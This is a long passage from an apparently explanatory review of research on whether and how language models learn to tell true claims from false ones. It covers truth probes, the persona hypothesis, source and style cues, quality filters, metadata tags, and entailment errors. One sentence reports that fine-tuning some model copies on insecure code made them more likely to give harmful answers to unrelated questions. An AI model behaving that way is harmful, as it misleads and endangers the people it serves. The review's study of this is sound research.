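This signal is weak even at face value. If one mention in a document is certain-false, the probability that another is also certain-false rises from 2.1% to only about 4.3%. Averaged over all pairs, knowing one mention's label reduces uncertainty about another's by about 0.0003 bits. If the labels clustered perfectly, so that every document was all true or all false, the reduction would be 0.146 bits, about 500 times as much. Documents in the dataset average about 24 labelled mentions, so a model that has read most of one has more evidence, but even 24 times 0.0003 bits is only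 about 5% of the maximum. The one-layer model learned to separate true from false with a reduction as small as 0.011 bits, when 99.9% of examples were true. That is about 40 times the reduction from a single pair, although large models also train on far more text.

A bigger problem is that the label marks events the text describes as not having happened, rather than false claims. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who present the dataset in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge from the text alone. If a document confidently described an invented battle, annotators would therefore label its events as certain to have happened.

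The annotation rules also produce some clustering by themselves. Under one rule, if an event did not happen, annotators should give the same label to every event that was a precondition for it. These linked events will usually be in the same document, so one label can lead to more of the same label there. It isn't clear how much of the doubling comes from this rule.

The choice of documents could contribute too. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but they come from *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which uses the introductory sections of English Wikipedia articles. About a third cover military conflicts, a tenth hurricanes and 6% concert tours. An article about a failed siege probably mentions more events that did not happen than one about a concert tour, even if both are accurate.

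These figures measure whether statements that something did not happen tend to appear together, and they come from a source that contains relatively few falsehoods, so they don't test the hypothesis. False claims plausibly cluster on conspiracy websites, for example, but these data don't show how strong the effect is across a training corpus. To find out, someone would have to check the claims in a sample of documents against outside evidence and count how often false ones appear together.

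### The persona hypothesis

In 2023, Joshi and colleagues proposed an earlier version of this idea that starts from sources rather than claims. No source is right about everything, so a model trained to predict text on many topics has to connect sources that are truthful about different things. It can do this if the sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, write in similar ways and share many beliefs. Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model groups such sources into a truthful persona, infers from the text so far which persona is writing, and continues the text as that persona would.

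They tested this on Alpaca, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions, using the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions. They trained linear probes on Alpaca's activations to predict whether its answer would be truthful before it began generating the answer. The best probe had an F1 score of about 65%, where 100% is perfect. Its score rose as the model processed more of the question, and it beat random guessing in five of the six largest question categories. Since there was no answer yet, the probe must have relied on something in the question, possibly its style or a false assumption.

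They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others, with no facts in common. In another run they used untruthful answers. As controls, they fine-tuned it on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. An automatic judge scored the first column, and the researchers themselves scored the others:

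| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, researchers | Other misconceptions, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The rise from 39% to 74% is large, and fine-tuning on a fifth of the data worked as well as fine-tuning on four-fifths. This is consistent with the model already having a truthful persona and only needing to learn to use it. Practice at answering questions doesn't seem to explain the rise, because neither control made Alpaca more truthful.

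But Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model could do well by learning to contradict the question. The last column in the table, which covers a different set of misconceptions, gives some reason to take this seriously. Truthful fine-tuning added only 5 percentage points there, less than the margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. The drop after untruthful fine-tuning was much clearer. It may be easier to make a model untruthful in general than to make it truthful, or the model may have learned a habit from the truthful answers that helps mainly on TruthfulQA.

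### An experiment with arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations to test whether this kind of generalization depends on sources having shared features. Each equation starts with the name of its source and uses an invented operator that has a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful source gives 5 when the operator is applied to 3 and 2, while an untruthful source gives 1. In the corpus with personas, truthful sources used the true meaning of every operator 80% to 100% of the time, and untruthful sources at most 20% of the time. In the corpus without personas, each source was truthful about some operators and untruthful about others, with little overlap between sources.

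The researchers then added new sources whose training text used three of the operators but never the fourth. In the corpus with personas, the model gave the true answer on the fourth operator for a source that had been truthful on the other three, and the false answer for one that had been untruthful. This pattern did not appear in the corpus without personas, where the model gave false answers even for the most truthful new source, matching the older source with the most similar record. So a model can fail to generalize even when its corpus contains every true answer, if nothing connects the sources that give those answers.

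The model seems to compute both the true and the false answer and then pick the one that suits the source. Probes on its activations just before it wrote its answer recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time, whichever kind of source the equation named. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation at most 48% of the time. If larger models do the same, fine-tuning may work on few examples because it only has to change which answer the model picks.

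Joshi and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this result. Each source had its own label in the equations, whereas a real model has to infer the source from the text. The truthful sources agreed on nearly everything, and true and false answers were equally easy to compute. Neither condition need hold on the web. They also note that the experiments show that some feature separates truthful from untruthful text but don't identify it, so it could be superficial. On their account, a model also couldn't generalize truthfully to a context where it has seen no truthful statements.

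### What "true" means in these experiments

In the arithmetic corpus, the researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. With two sources in each persona, a model that learns to separate the groups has learned two consistent ways of using the operators. Nothing in the equations shows which is true. If the researchers swapped the labels, the corpus and the trained model would look much the same.

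True and false attributes differ statistically in the corpus of subjects and attributes only because the false ones are random. "True" there means frequent in training. Suppose that only 1% of the examples were true. With 512 attributes, the true attribute would still follow its subject 1.2% of the time, about six times as often as each false one, at 0.2%. A model could therefore learn the facts from a corpus that is almost entirely false, because the errors are spread across all the attributes.

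That advantage disappears when the errors are coherent. If 60% of the examples gave Sydney as Australia's capital, with similar errors for other countries, a model would memorize the false attributes because they were more frequent. Comparing recalled and stated attributes would then flag the Canberra claim as the mismatch. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that false claims in real text aren't chosen uniformly at random. They also note that their corpus has only one type of fact and none of the logical links between claims that real text contains, such as the rule that nobody is both alive and dead.

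### Truth directions in larger models

If training produces a general truth signal, researchers should be able to find it in models trained on ordinary text rather than artificial corpora. They look for a truth direction, a set of weights that a linear probe can apply to a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones on many topics. The probe learns these weights from labelled examples, but the model never had those labels. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

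The probe might respond only to the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this for the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023. On most of their datasets, a classifier that uses only the words scores close to chance. In one test, probes were trained on plain and negated statements about cities, then tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. The word-based classifier scored 0.50, while probes on two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.96 and 0.99.

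The result was different when the probes were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The word-based classifier got every test statement wrong, presumably because the order of numbers that makes "larger than" true makes "smaller than" false. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, so it had apparently learned something close to the order of the numbers. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time, not much better than guessing.

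A truth direction also depends on the layer of the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new statements of this kind almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they misclassified nearly all negated statements, rating true ones as false and false ones as true. A probe trained on an early layer may therefore have learned to detect whether a city and country belong together rather than whether the sentence is true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise reports that probes are most accurate in the middle layers.

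Negation is a good test of whether a model represents truth or only word association, since "Paris is not in France" contains the same associated words as "Paris is in France." Probes in the middle layers pass this test, which is some of the better evidence that large models represent more than which words go together.

The signal is weaker when a statement requires calculation. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. As with arithmetic, probes could separate true statements from false ones only in later layers, and they carried over less well as the number of steps increased. The researchers conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions considerably, and could make them work better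 on other recalled facts.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a related limit in small language models. It compares a single direction with a full probe that can use all of the activations. The more facts a model is unable to produce, the worse the single direction performs relative to the probe. This is consistent with the order in which the one-layer model learned, since a model can't check a claim against a fact it hasn't memorized. The paper finds its direction from pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Without labels, this method can find the line along which the pairs differ but not which end of it is true, a problem that also arose with the arithmetic sources.

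A model can also have a truth signal and still answer according to what sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of OLMo 3, an open model, saved throughout its training. Their prompts gave examples of obvious claims labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that went by plausibility would do well on the examples and badly on the test. During training, the model switched back and forth between answering according to what is true and what sounds true, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

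Accuracy on some of their other tests swung sharply during training. In one, the answers in the prompt happened to go up by one each time, and the model had to do the sum instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Another test, closer to the persona hypothesis, gave the model about a hundred biographical facts about a historical figure without naming the person. From 2 trillion tokens on, the model could name the figure about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about the person's life varied between 20% and 95% from one saved copy to the next. Evidently, a model can work out who is speaking without using everything it knows about that speaker.

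Wen and colleagues found similar variation after fine-tuning. When they trained different copies of the model on insecure computer code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others slightly less likely. They did not try fine-tuning on truthful answers. If its effects vary in the same way, Alpaca's rise from 39% to 74% may depend partly on when its underlying model's training happened to stop.

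## Using source and style cues to decide what a model learns

A model may distinguish reliable text from unreliable text and still learn as much from one as from the other. Rejecting a false claim here means learning less from text that states it, so that training on that text changes the model's later answers less than training on reliable text would. Ordinary training could produce this behavior if some visible feature, such as a website's name, a formal style or bad spelling, correlates with how reliable the text is. A developer can also remove unreliable text, give it less weight in training, or label it.

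### A tag that marks reliable definitions

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training is enough for a model to learn which sources to believe. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen, and on definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "qwerty" is a tag that stands in for a source, and it had no meaning before the experiment. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and those with a different tag never did. An unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers placed abc in the UK.

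In a second round of fine-tuning, the model saw definitions of new aliases under both tags, without any questions. All the new definitions were correct, so only the tags could make a difference. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Its training loss on the two sets of definitions was almost the same, so it had learned to predict both about equally well but used the reliably tagged ones more in its answers. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

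One partial explanation concerns the direction in which each training example shifts the model's weights. After the first round, the shift from a definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the shift from questions about the same person, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The model may instead store each definition with its tag and look up the tag when it answers, but this seems less likely because a probe on the model's activations during questions could not recover which tag had accompanied an alias.

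The effect was small, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. It weakened when each training step used more examples, though overall performance fell too. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, models showed the effect only if the definition ended with the person's name. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Web pages don't always use the same word order, so the effect may be less consistent there.

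The unreliable tag didn't block learning either. In the first round, the model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had partly absorbed the false ones. On direct questions about names, the model also did better with definitions under a third, new tag than with those under the reliable tag. This is the opposite of what one would expect if it had simply learned to favour the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, which did not occur when they combined the two rounds into one.

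In other runs, the tags were less reliable. A tag that was right half the time had no influence. When the tags correctly distinguished true definitions from false ones 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false definitions under the mostly reliable tag more than the true ones under the mostly unreliable tag, even though the answers in its training text contradicted the false ones. A source's record can therefore outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim. This could help a model reject a falsehood that appears mainly in poor sources, but it would also lead the model to accept the mistakes of a source that is usually right.

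### Preferences for style and spelling

Real text has no such tags, but it does have style and spelling. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether Meta's LLaMA-2-7B already responds to them. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. For each person, they wrote five passages in one style with one set of facts and five in another style with a conflicting set. After fine-tuning the model on all of them, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two versions of each fact. The table shows how often the version from the first style got the higher probability, so 50% means no preference:

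| Comparison | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |
| Good spelling or poor spelling | 59.5% |

The averages combine results that varied widely by type of fact. The well-spelled version won 74.5% of the conflicts over birth dates but only 48.1% of those over degree subjects. The newspaper version beat the novel version in 80.1% of conflicts over birth dates and 55.0% of those over employers.

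The model still preferred the newspaper version 64.8% of the time when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family and reached 77.3% in Pythia-6.9B. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, scored 57.2% and 60.1%.

These scores may partly reflect how easily the model learns facts from each style. It also learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles when no facts conflicted, and a birth date is probably harder to pick out of a sentence that begins "Once upon a time". Another experiment suggests that ease of learning is not the whole explanation.

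### Agreement with the majority

Li and colleagues propose that a model learns which features go with text that agrees with the rest of its corpus, and then learns more from text with those features. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, that contradicted each other about every person. For some people, the training text also included passages with no named source, some supporting A's version and some B's. For the others, it contained only the two conflicting reports. The researchers measured which version the model preferred for this second set, where only the newspapers' record on the other people could lead it to favour either one.

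When the extra passages supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference. As A's share of the support grew, so did the model's preference for A. The same thing happened when all the reports came from one invented newspaper, *Global News*, and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000, so the cue doesn't have to be a fixed name. When the support was nine to one, the preference levelled off after about ten passes through the data.

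The same method changed the preference for newspaper style over novel style. The preference disappeared when the extra passages supported both styles equally, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novel style. The styles were the same in each case, so ease of learning can't explain the reversal.

Since all the people were invented, neither version of any fact was true. The model had learned which sources agreed with most of the other passages, so the cue has the same weaknesses as a majority vote. On a popular misconception, the model would learn less from the sources that correct it. If one author had written all nine supporting passages, the model would presumably come to favor the newspaper just as much. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model because they seem consistent with other text.

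The cue can still be useful when the majority is usually right. It lets a source's record on widely covered subjects affect how much a model learns from that source on subjects that few texts cover. Truth discovery does something similar with explicit accuracy scores. But both experiments used artificial text and mostly fine-tuning, so neither shows how much these cues affect a model during its original training on web text.

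### Dropping, discounting or marking text

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model picking up such cues can use them directly. Take the earlier example of 70 sentences that give Canberra as Australia's capital and 30 that give Sydney. Suppose that 60 of the Canberra sentences and 10 of the Sydney ones are on carefully edited pages, and the other 10 and 20 are on careless pages. The table shows the probability of Canberra that minimizes the loss under each approach:

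| What the developer does | Probability of Canberra |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| Counts careless pages at a tenth of their weight | 0.84 |
| Drops careless pages | 0.86 |
| Marks every page, then asks with the "careful" mark | 0.86 |
| Marks every page, then asks with the "careless" mark | 0.33 |

Dropping a page is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so one formula covers the first three rows:

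new odds of Canberra = old odds × (average weight of Canberra sentences / average weight of Sydney sentences)

With careless pages at a tenth of their weight, the average weight is 61/70, or 0.87, for the Canberra claim and 12/30, or 0.40, for the Sydney claim, so the odds of Canberra rise from 2.3 to 5.1. If careless and careful pages had the same mix of claims, the averages would be equal and the odds would not change. If the Sydney error were more common on careful pages, the odds of Canberra would fall. Dropping or discounting text therefore helps only if errors are more common in that text than in the rest.

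Dropping is simple and saves computation, but it discards the 10 true sentences along with the 20 false ones, a loss that matters when few other pages state the same facts. Discounting keeps some of the true sentences' influence, but someone has to choose the weights. Some methods automatically adjust how much training text comes from each domain. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that these methods need a list of domains, which is usually coarse, and a target loss, which does not always predict test performance.

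Marking keeps all the text and postpones the choice of source until someone uses the model. But most questions have no mark, and for those the model would be back at 0.70 in this simple calculation. Marks could improve answers to unmarked questions only by changing what the model learns, as the random tags did.

### What quality filters select

Developers use quality filters to remove text on a large scale. In the common type, described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of high-quality documents from ordinary web text. The classifier then scores every document by how much it resembles the high-quality set, and developers keep the top-scoring fraction.

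*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that, on inspection, the 25 documents ranked highest by such scores were well structured and rich in knowledge, while the 25 ranked lowest were badly written or uninformative. If badly written documents also contain more factual errors, filtering by these scores will remove some of those errors.

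But no step in the procedure checks whether a claim is true. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines a classifier meant to score how educational a document is. Rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it past the filter. An encyclopedia-style article that gives Sydney as Australia's capital would presumably benefit in the same way. Filters may also remove good text because it is in dialect or colloquial language, according to a finding cited in *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025).

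There is little direct evidence on whether filtering makes models more accurate about facts. Gao and colleagues trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on DCLM, a public corpus of web text. Keeping only the 70% of documents that a quality classifier scored highest raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2 to 37.8. Training on 50% more text without the extra filter also gave 37.8. The same classifier had already filtered DCLM, so these results show only the effect of filtering a second time. They trained each model once and tested it on at most 1,000 questions, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

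*Gaperon* (2025) reports that the DCLM classifier tends to give very high scores to web pages onto which test questions have sometimes leaked. If a developer keeps only the top-scoring 5% of documents and these include nearly all the leaked questions, the questions' share of the training text rises about twentyfold. A model may then do better on a test because the answers were in its training text. The classifier developed for the Gaperon models did not noticeably favour such pages, so the effect depends on how developers build the filter.

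*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) challenges filtering more broadly. It reports that when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce, not filtering works best. It says that false text that looks just like high-quality text could be harmful, but that Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most training corpora, does not seem to contain much of it. A filter based on style would miss this kind of false text. Even if filtering leaves a model's overall performance unchanged, it could still affect which of two rival claims the model favours.

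### Naming the source in training text

Marking text removes the need to decide in advance which sources are good. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this approach by measuring how many bits of knowledge a model can store per parameter. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared 100 times. They then mixed in seven times as much junk text, consisting of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The models stored about one-twentieth as much of the useful knowledge as they did without the junk, even though they had seen it just as often.

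Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of what it meant, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

The junk text differed from the useful text only in that its facts rarely recurred, not in being false. When the junk repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it didn't harm the model's learning of useful facts, even without a token. The experiment therefore shows that a mark can help a model learn from sources whose facts recur, which would include a website that repeats the same false stories.

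Gao and colleagues tried the idea on real web text. They put each page's domain name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the names out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The model averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.0 for the extra filtering described above. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7. Without the final stage, the model's average dropped to 50.3. On TruthfulQA, domain names raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, though this gain could again be partly chance.

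The average did not change when the researchers replaced each domain name with a random string, so the benefit comes from marking which pages share a domain rather than from the meaning of the names. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or that it may only organize the corpus better without learning which sources are good. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right, and only the first would help a model reject false claims.

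The names also let a user steer the trained model. It scored 54.7% on a test of common-sense questions with no address added. Putting "www.factmonster.com", a trivia website, before each question raised the score to 60.9%, while "boards.4chan.org", an anonymous message board known for offensive content, lowered it to 53.6%. Invented addresses such as "www.factquizmaster.com" can help too. The model evidently responds to how an address sounds, so an unreliable website with a respectable-sounding name might also benefit.

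Marking sources in training text can also make a model worse at recognizing unmarked sources. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. In some runs, half the strings began with labels that identified the grammar. The labels made the next symbol easier to predict when the test included them. When it didn't, the average loss was about the same as for a model trained without labels.

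But the average concealed a difference between short and long prompts. The researchers gave the models the start of a string and checked whether they completed it grammatically:

| Length of prompt | No labels in training | Partial labels | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 symbols | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 symbols | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 symbols | 83% | 86% | 82% |

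Probes showed that the models trained with more detailed labels were much worse at identifying the grammar from a short prompt, probably because the labels had removed the need to learn to infer it from the string. A factual question is usually short and contains few clues about which kind of source should answer it, so it resembles the prompts on which labels did harm. However, grammars are far simpler than web pages, and these models had no final training stage without labels like the one Gao and colleagues used.

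### Source cues in the prompt

Models also respond to sources when they read conflicting claims in a prompt, though this changes only their answer to that prompt, not what they have learned. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this in *Whose Facts Win?* using 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. The researchers measured how much attributing the tables to invented sources shifted the models' answers.

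All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. Overall, they ranked government bodies highest, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both government bodies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed this order. When two social media users each had a copy of the same table and a government body contradicted them, all the models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. The shift was almost as large, at 30.0 points, when both copies came from the same user. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still chose the government's version. The models were therefore responding mainly to how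 often the text appeared rather than to how many sources supported it.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, to give the same answer whether or not one of the tables appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition in conflicts between government and social media from 33.2 points to 7.2. The improvement carried over to these new kinds of source, since the fine-tuning examples included only newspapers and private individuals. But the test used the same format of tables and multiple-choice questions, and the repeated text was an exact copy, so it doesn't show whether the model would also discount a claim that several pages repeat in different words.

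## Plausibility, logical consistency and truth

A source's record and a claim's popularity both show how well a claim fits the rest of the corpus. Logical consistency is a different kind of check that also needs no labels. Australia has one capital, so a model that accepts both Canberra and Sydney as the capital has made a mistake, however many sources support each.

A set of claims can be consistent even if every claim in it is false. "Sydney is the capital of Australia", "the federal parliament meets in Sydney" and "Canberra has never been a seat of government" are consistent with each other, but all three are false. Two plausible claims can also contradict each other. Heights of 29,029 and 29,035 feet for Mount Everest both sound right, but they can't both be correct.

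Logical relations also differ in form from co-occurrence. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Arsenal defeated Chelsea" entails "Arsenal played Chelsea", but the second claim doesn't entail the first, because Arsenal could have lost. PMI gives the pair the same score in either order. A model trained to predict the next word learns conditional probabilities, which can differ with the order, but a conditional probability can be high even when there are exceptions, and entailment allows none. If 99% of places with a cathedral are cities, having a cathedral is good evidence of being a city but doesn't entail it.

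Writers also leave most entailed claims unstated. Few match reports that say Arsenal defeated Chelsea add that the two teams played. But contradictory claims often appear together, because an article correcting the misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital has to mention it. So how often two claims appear together is a poor guide to whether both can be true.

Counts also cannot distinguish impossible claims from unlikely ones. If a claim is missing from a million independently sampled documents, the rate at which it appears in such documents could still be as high as about three in a million (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Standard language models give every possible next word some probability, so they have no separate value that marks a claim as impossible. They may well give an impossible claim in familiar words a higher probability than a true claim in unfamiliar words.

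### Contradictions among three claims

Any two of the claims "Ann is taller than Bo", "Bo is taller than Cy" and "Cy is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three can't. If the first two are true, Ann is taller than Cy, which rules out the third. A program that only checks whether each pair of claims can be true together will miss the contradiction.

Exact pair frequencies would reveal this contradiction, though. Suppose that all six orders of height are equally common across many groups of three people. Each claim is then true in 1/2 of the groups and each pair in 1/6. At least one of the claims is true in every group. If t is the share of groups where all three are true, the usual rule for combining overlapping shares gives:

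1 = (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) − (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6) + t

The first two terms come to 1, so t must be 0.

In other cases even exact pair frequencies are not enough. Suppose that Ann, Bo and Cy each toss a fair coin to decide whether to join the red team or the blue team. Consider the claims that Ann and Bo are on different teams, that Bo and Cy are, and that Ann and Cy are. With only two teams, the number of true claims is always even:

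| Who is alone on a team | Ann and Bo differ | Bo and Cy differ | Ann and Cy differ | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | false | false | false | 1/4 |
| Ann | true | false | true | 1/4 |
| Bo | true | true | false | 1/4 |
| Cy | false | true | true | 1/4 |

Each claim is true half the time, and any two are true together a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. Every pair therefore has a PMI of 0. Only a count of triples shows that the three claims are not independent. If they were, all three would be true in an eighth of cases, or about 100 of 800 groups, but the actual number is 0.

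This limit applies to pair counts, but not to every statistical learner. A language model predicts from all of the preceding text. Suppose there are two teams, and a passage says that Ann and Bo are on different teams, and so are Bo and Cy, then starts to say whether Ann and Cy are on the same team. A model that uses only one of the first two claims can do no better than 50-50, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that combines them can predict "same" with certainty, for a loss of 0. Next-word training therefore favors learning the rule for combining such claims if the corpus has enough passages like this.

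Counting combinations of claims gets harder as the sets of claims grow. Suppose an even number of 20 claims must be true, and they are otherwise random. Any 19 of them look independent, so the rule shows up only in combinations of all 20. There are over a million of those to count, so a learner has to find the rule some other way.

### Word association and facts

Zhang and colleagues found that models learned mostly word association from direct statements about invented countries, and learned the facts better from indirect passages. After training on direct statements, the models could name a city's famous animal but often failed to name the city when given the animal. On questions such as which city is famous for its lion, LLaMA 3 8B was right 52.5% of the time after direct statements and 97.5% after indirect passages. Google's Gemma 7B scored 49.9% and 92.5%.

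The gap was smaller on questions that also required common sense, such as which of two cities' famous animals runs faster. LLaMA's score rose from 65.0% to 84.0% and Gemma's from 55.0% to 68.0%. The models also handled negation better after training on the indirect passages. They assigned the city a lower probability when the sentence contained "is not", as a model that had learned the fact should.

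Zhang and colleagues think word association interferes with learning facts because models learn it faster. Once word association has brought the loss as low as it can go, there is no training signal left for learning them. They tested this by resetting parts of the trained models to their earlier state. Resetting the middle layers of a model trained on direct statements removed its ability to answer simple questions. Its weaker performance on multiple-choice questions remained, and depended on the lowest third of the layers.

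They then reset the upper two-thirds of the layers and trained the model again on the same direct statements. LLaMA 3 8B's multiple-choice score rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and its score on questions that combine two facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lowest third from the start did not help, probably because the word associations then formed in those layers instead. The higher scores support their explanation, though both remained far below the scores from training on indirect passages.

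Indirect passages also helped with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combined several of these facts, LLaMA 3 8B scored 74.6% after training on indirect passages and 61.3% after training on direct statements. But a developer can't easily rewrite a whole corpus this way, and the experiments cover only fine-tuning. A pretraining corpus states common facts in many more forms, so a model trained on it may be less able to rely on word association.

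### Whether one claim follows from another

A developer could look for false claims by asking a language model whether claims contradict or entail each other. This works only if the model judges the relation between the claims and not just how plausible each one is. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with pairs of sentences in which the first (the premise) might or might not entail the second (the conclusion). For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the other way round.

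They then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one from another pair. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail that he is a politician from Texas. After this change, the conclusion almost never followed from the premise. Separately, they asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, to estimate whether it was attested, meaning stated in the model's training text.

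With random premises, LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly label a conclusion as entailed if it had classified that conclusion as attested. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. About 10% of the random premises happened to entail the conclusion, so some of the answers counted as wrong were right. But these accidental entailments could explain the ratios only if they were more common among attested conclusions.

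Word frequency had a similar effect. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and specific claims often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore guess the direction of entailment from which phrase is more common. To isolate this effect, McKenna and colleagues replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", so that the models couldn't recall the conclusions. The models were then 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to affirm a false entailment when the premise's wording was rarer than the conclusion's.

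Changing the names in two claims shouldn't affect whether one follows from the other. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same reasoning holds for Helsinki and apples. But replacing the original names with other common names of the same type reduced the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rare names, the share was 66.5%. The models seem to have used names to retrieve memorized information, and familiar names in unfamiliar claims caused the most errors.

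These habits can look like reasoning because they often give the right answer. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", which is also well known. In the reverse direction the conclusion is just as well known, but it doesn't follow, because a company can own something it never bought. McKenna and colleagues compared pairs where familiarity with the conclusion pointed to the right answer with pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

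| Model | Familiarity points the right way | Familiarity points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 |

Telling the models to ignore what they had memorized changed little. All three models are now old. McKenna and colleagues saw the same errors in GPT-4, but newer models that reason at length before answering may do better. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tries to exploit this tendency by having a model generate factual variants of a question and use its answers to them as extra evidence. This may improve answers about entailment, but it still relies on what the model has memorized.

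Some errors are unrelated to memory. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) includes 180 pairs in which the premise and the conclusion are the same sentence. One model's answer for one pair was that the conclusion did not follow, on the grounds that identical statements involve no inference. One error in 180 hardly matters in practice, but entailment allows no exceptions, and a statement following from itself is the simplest case.

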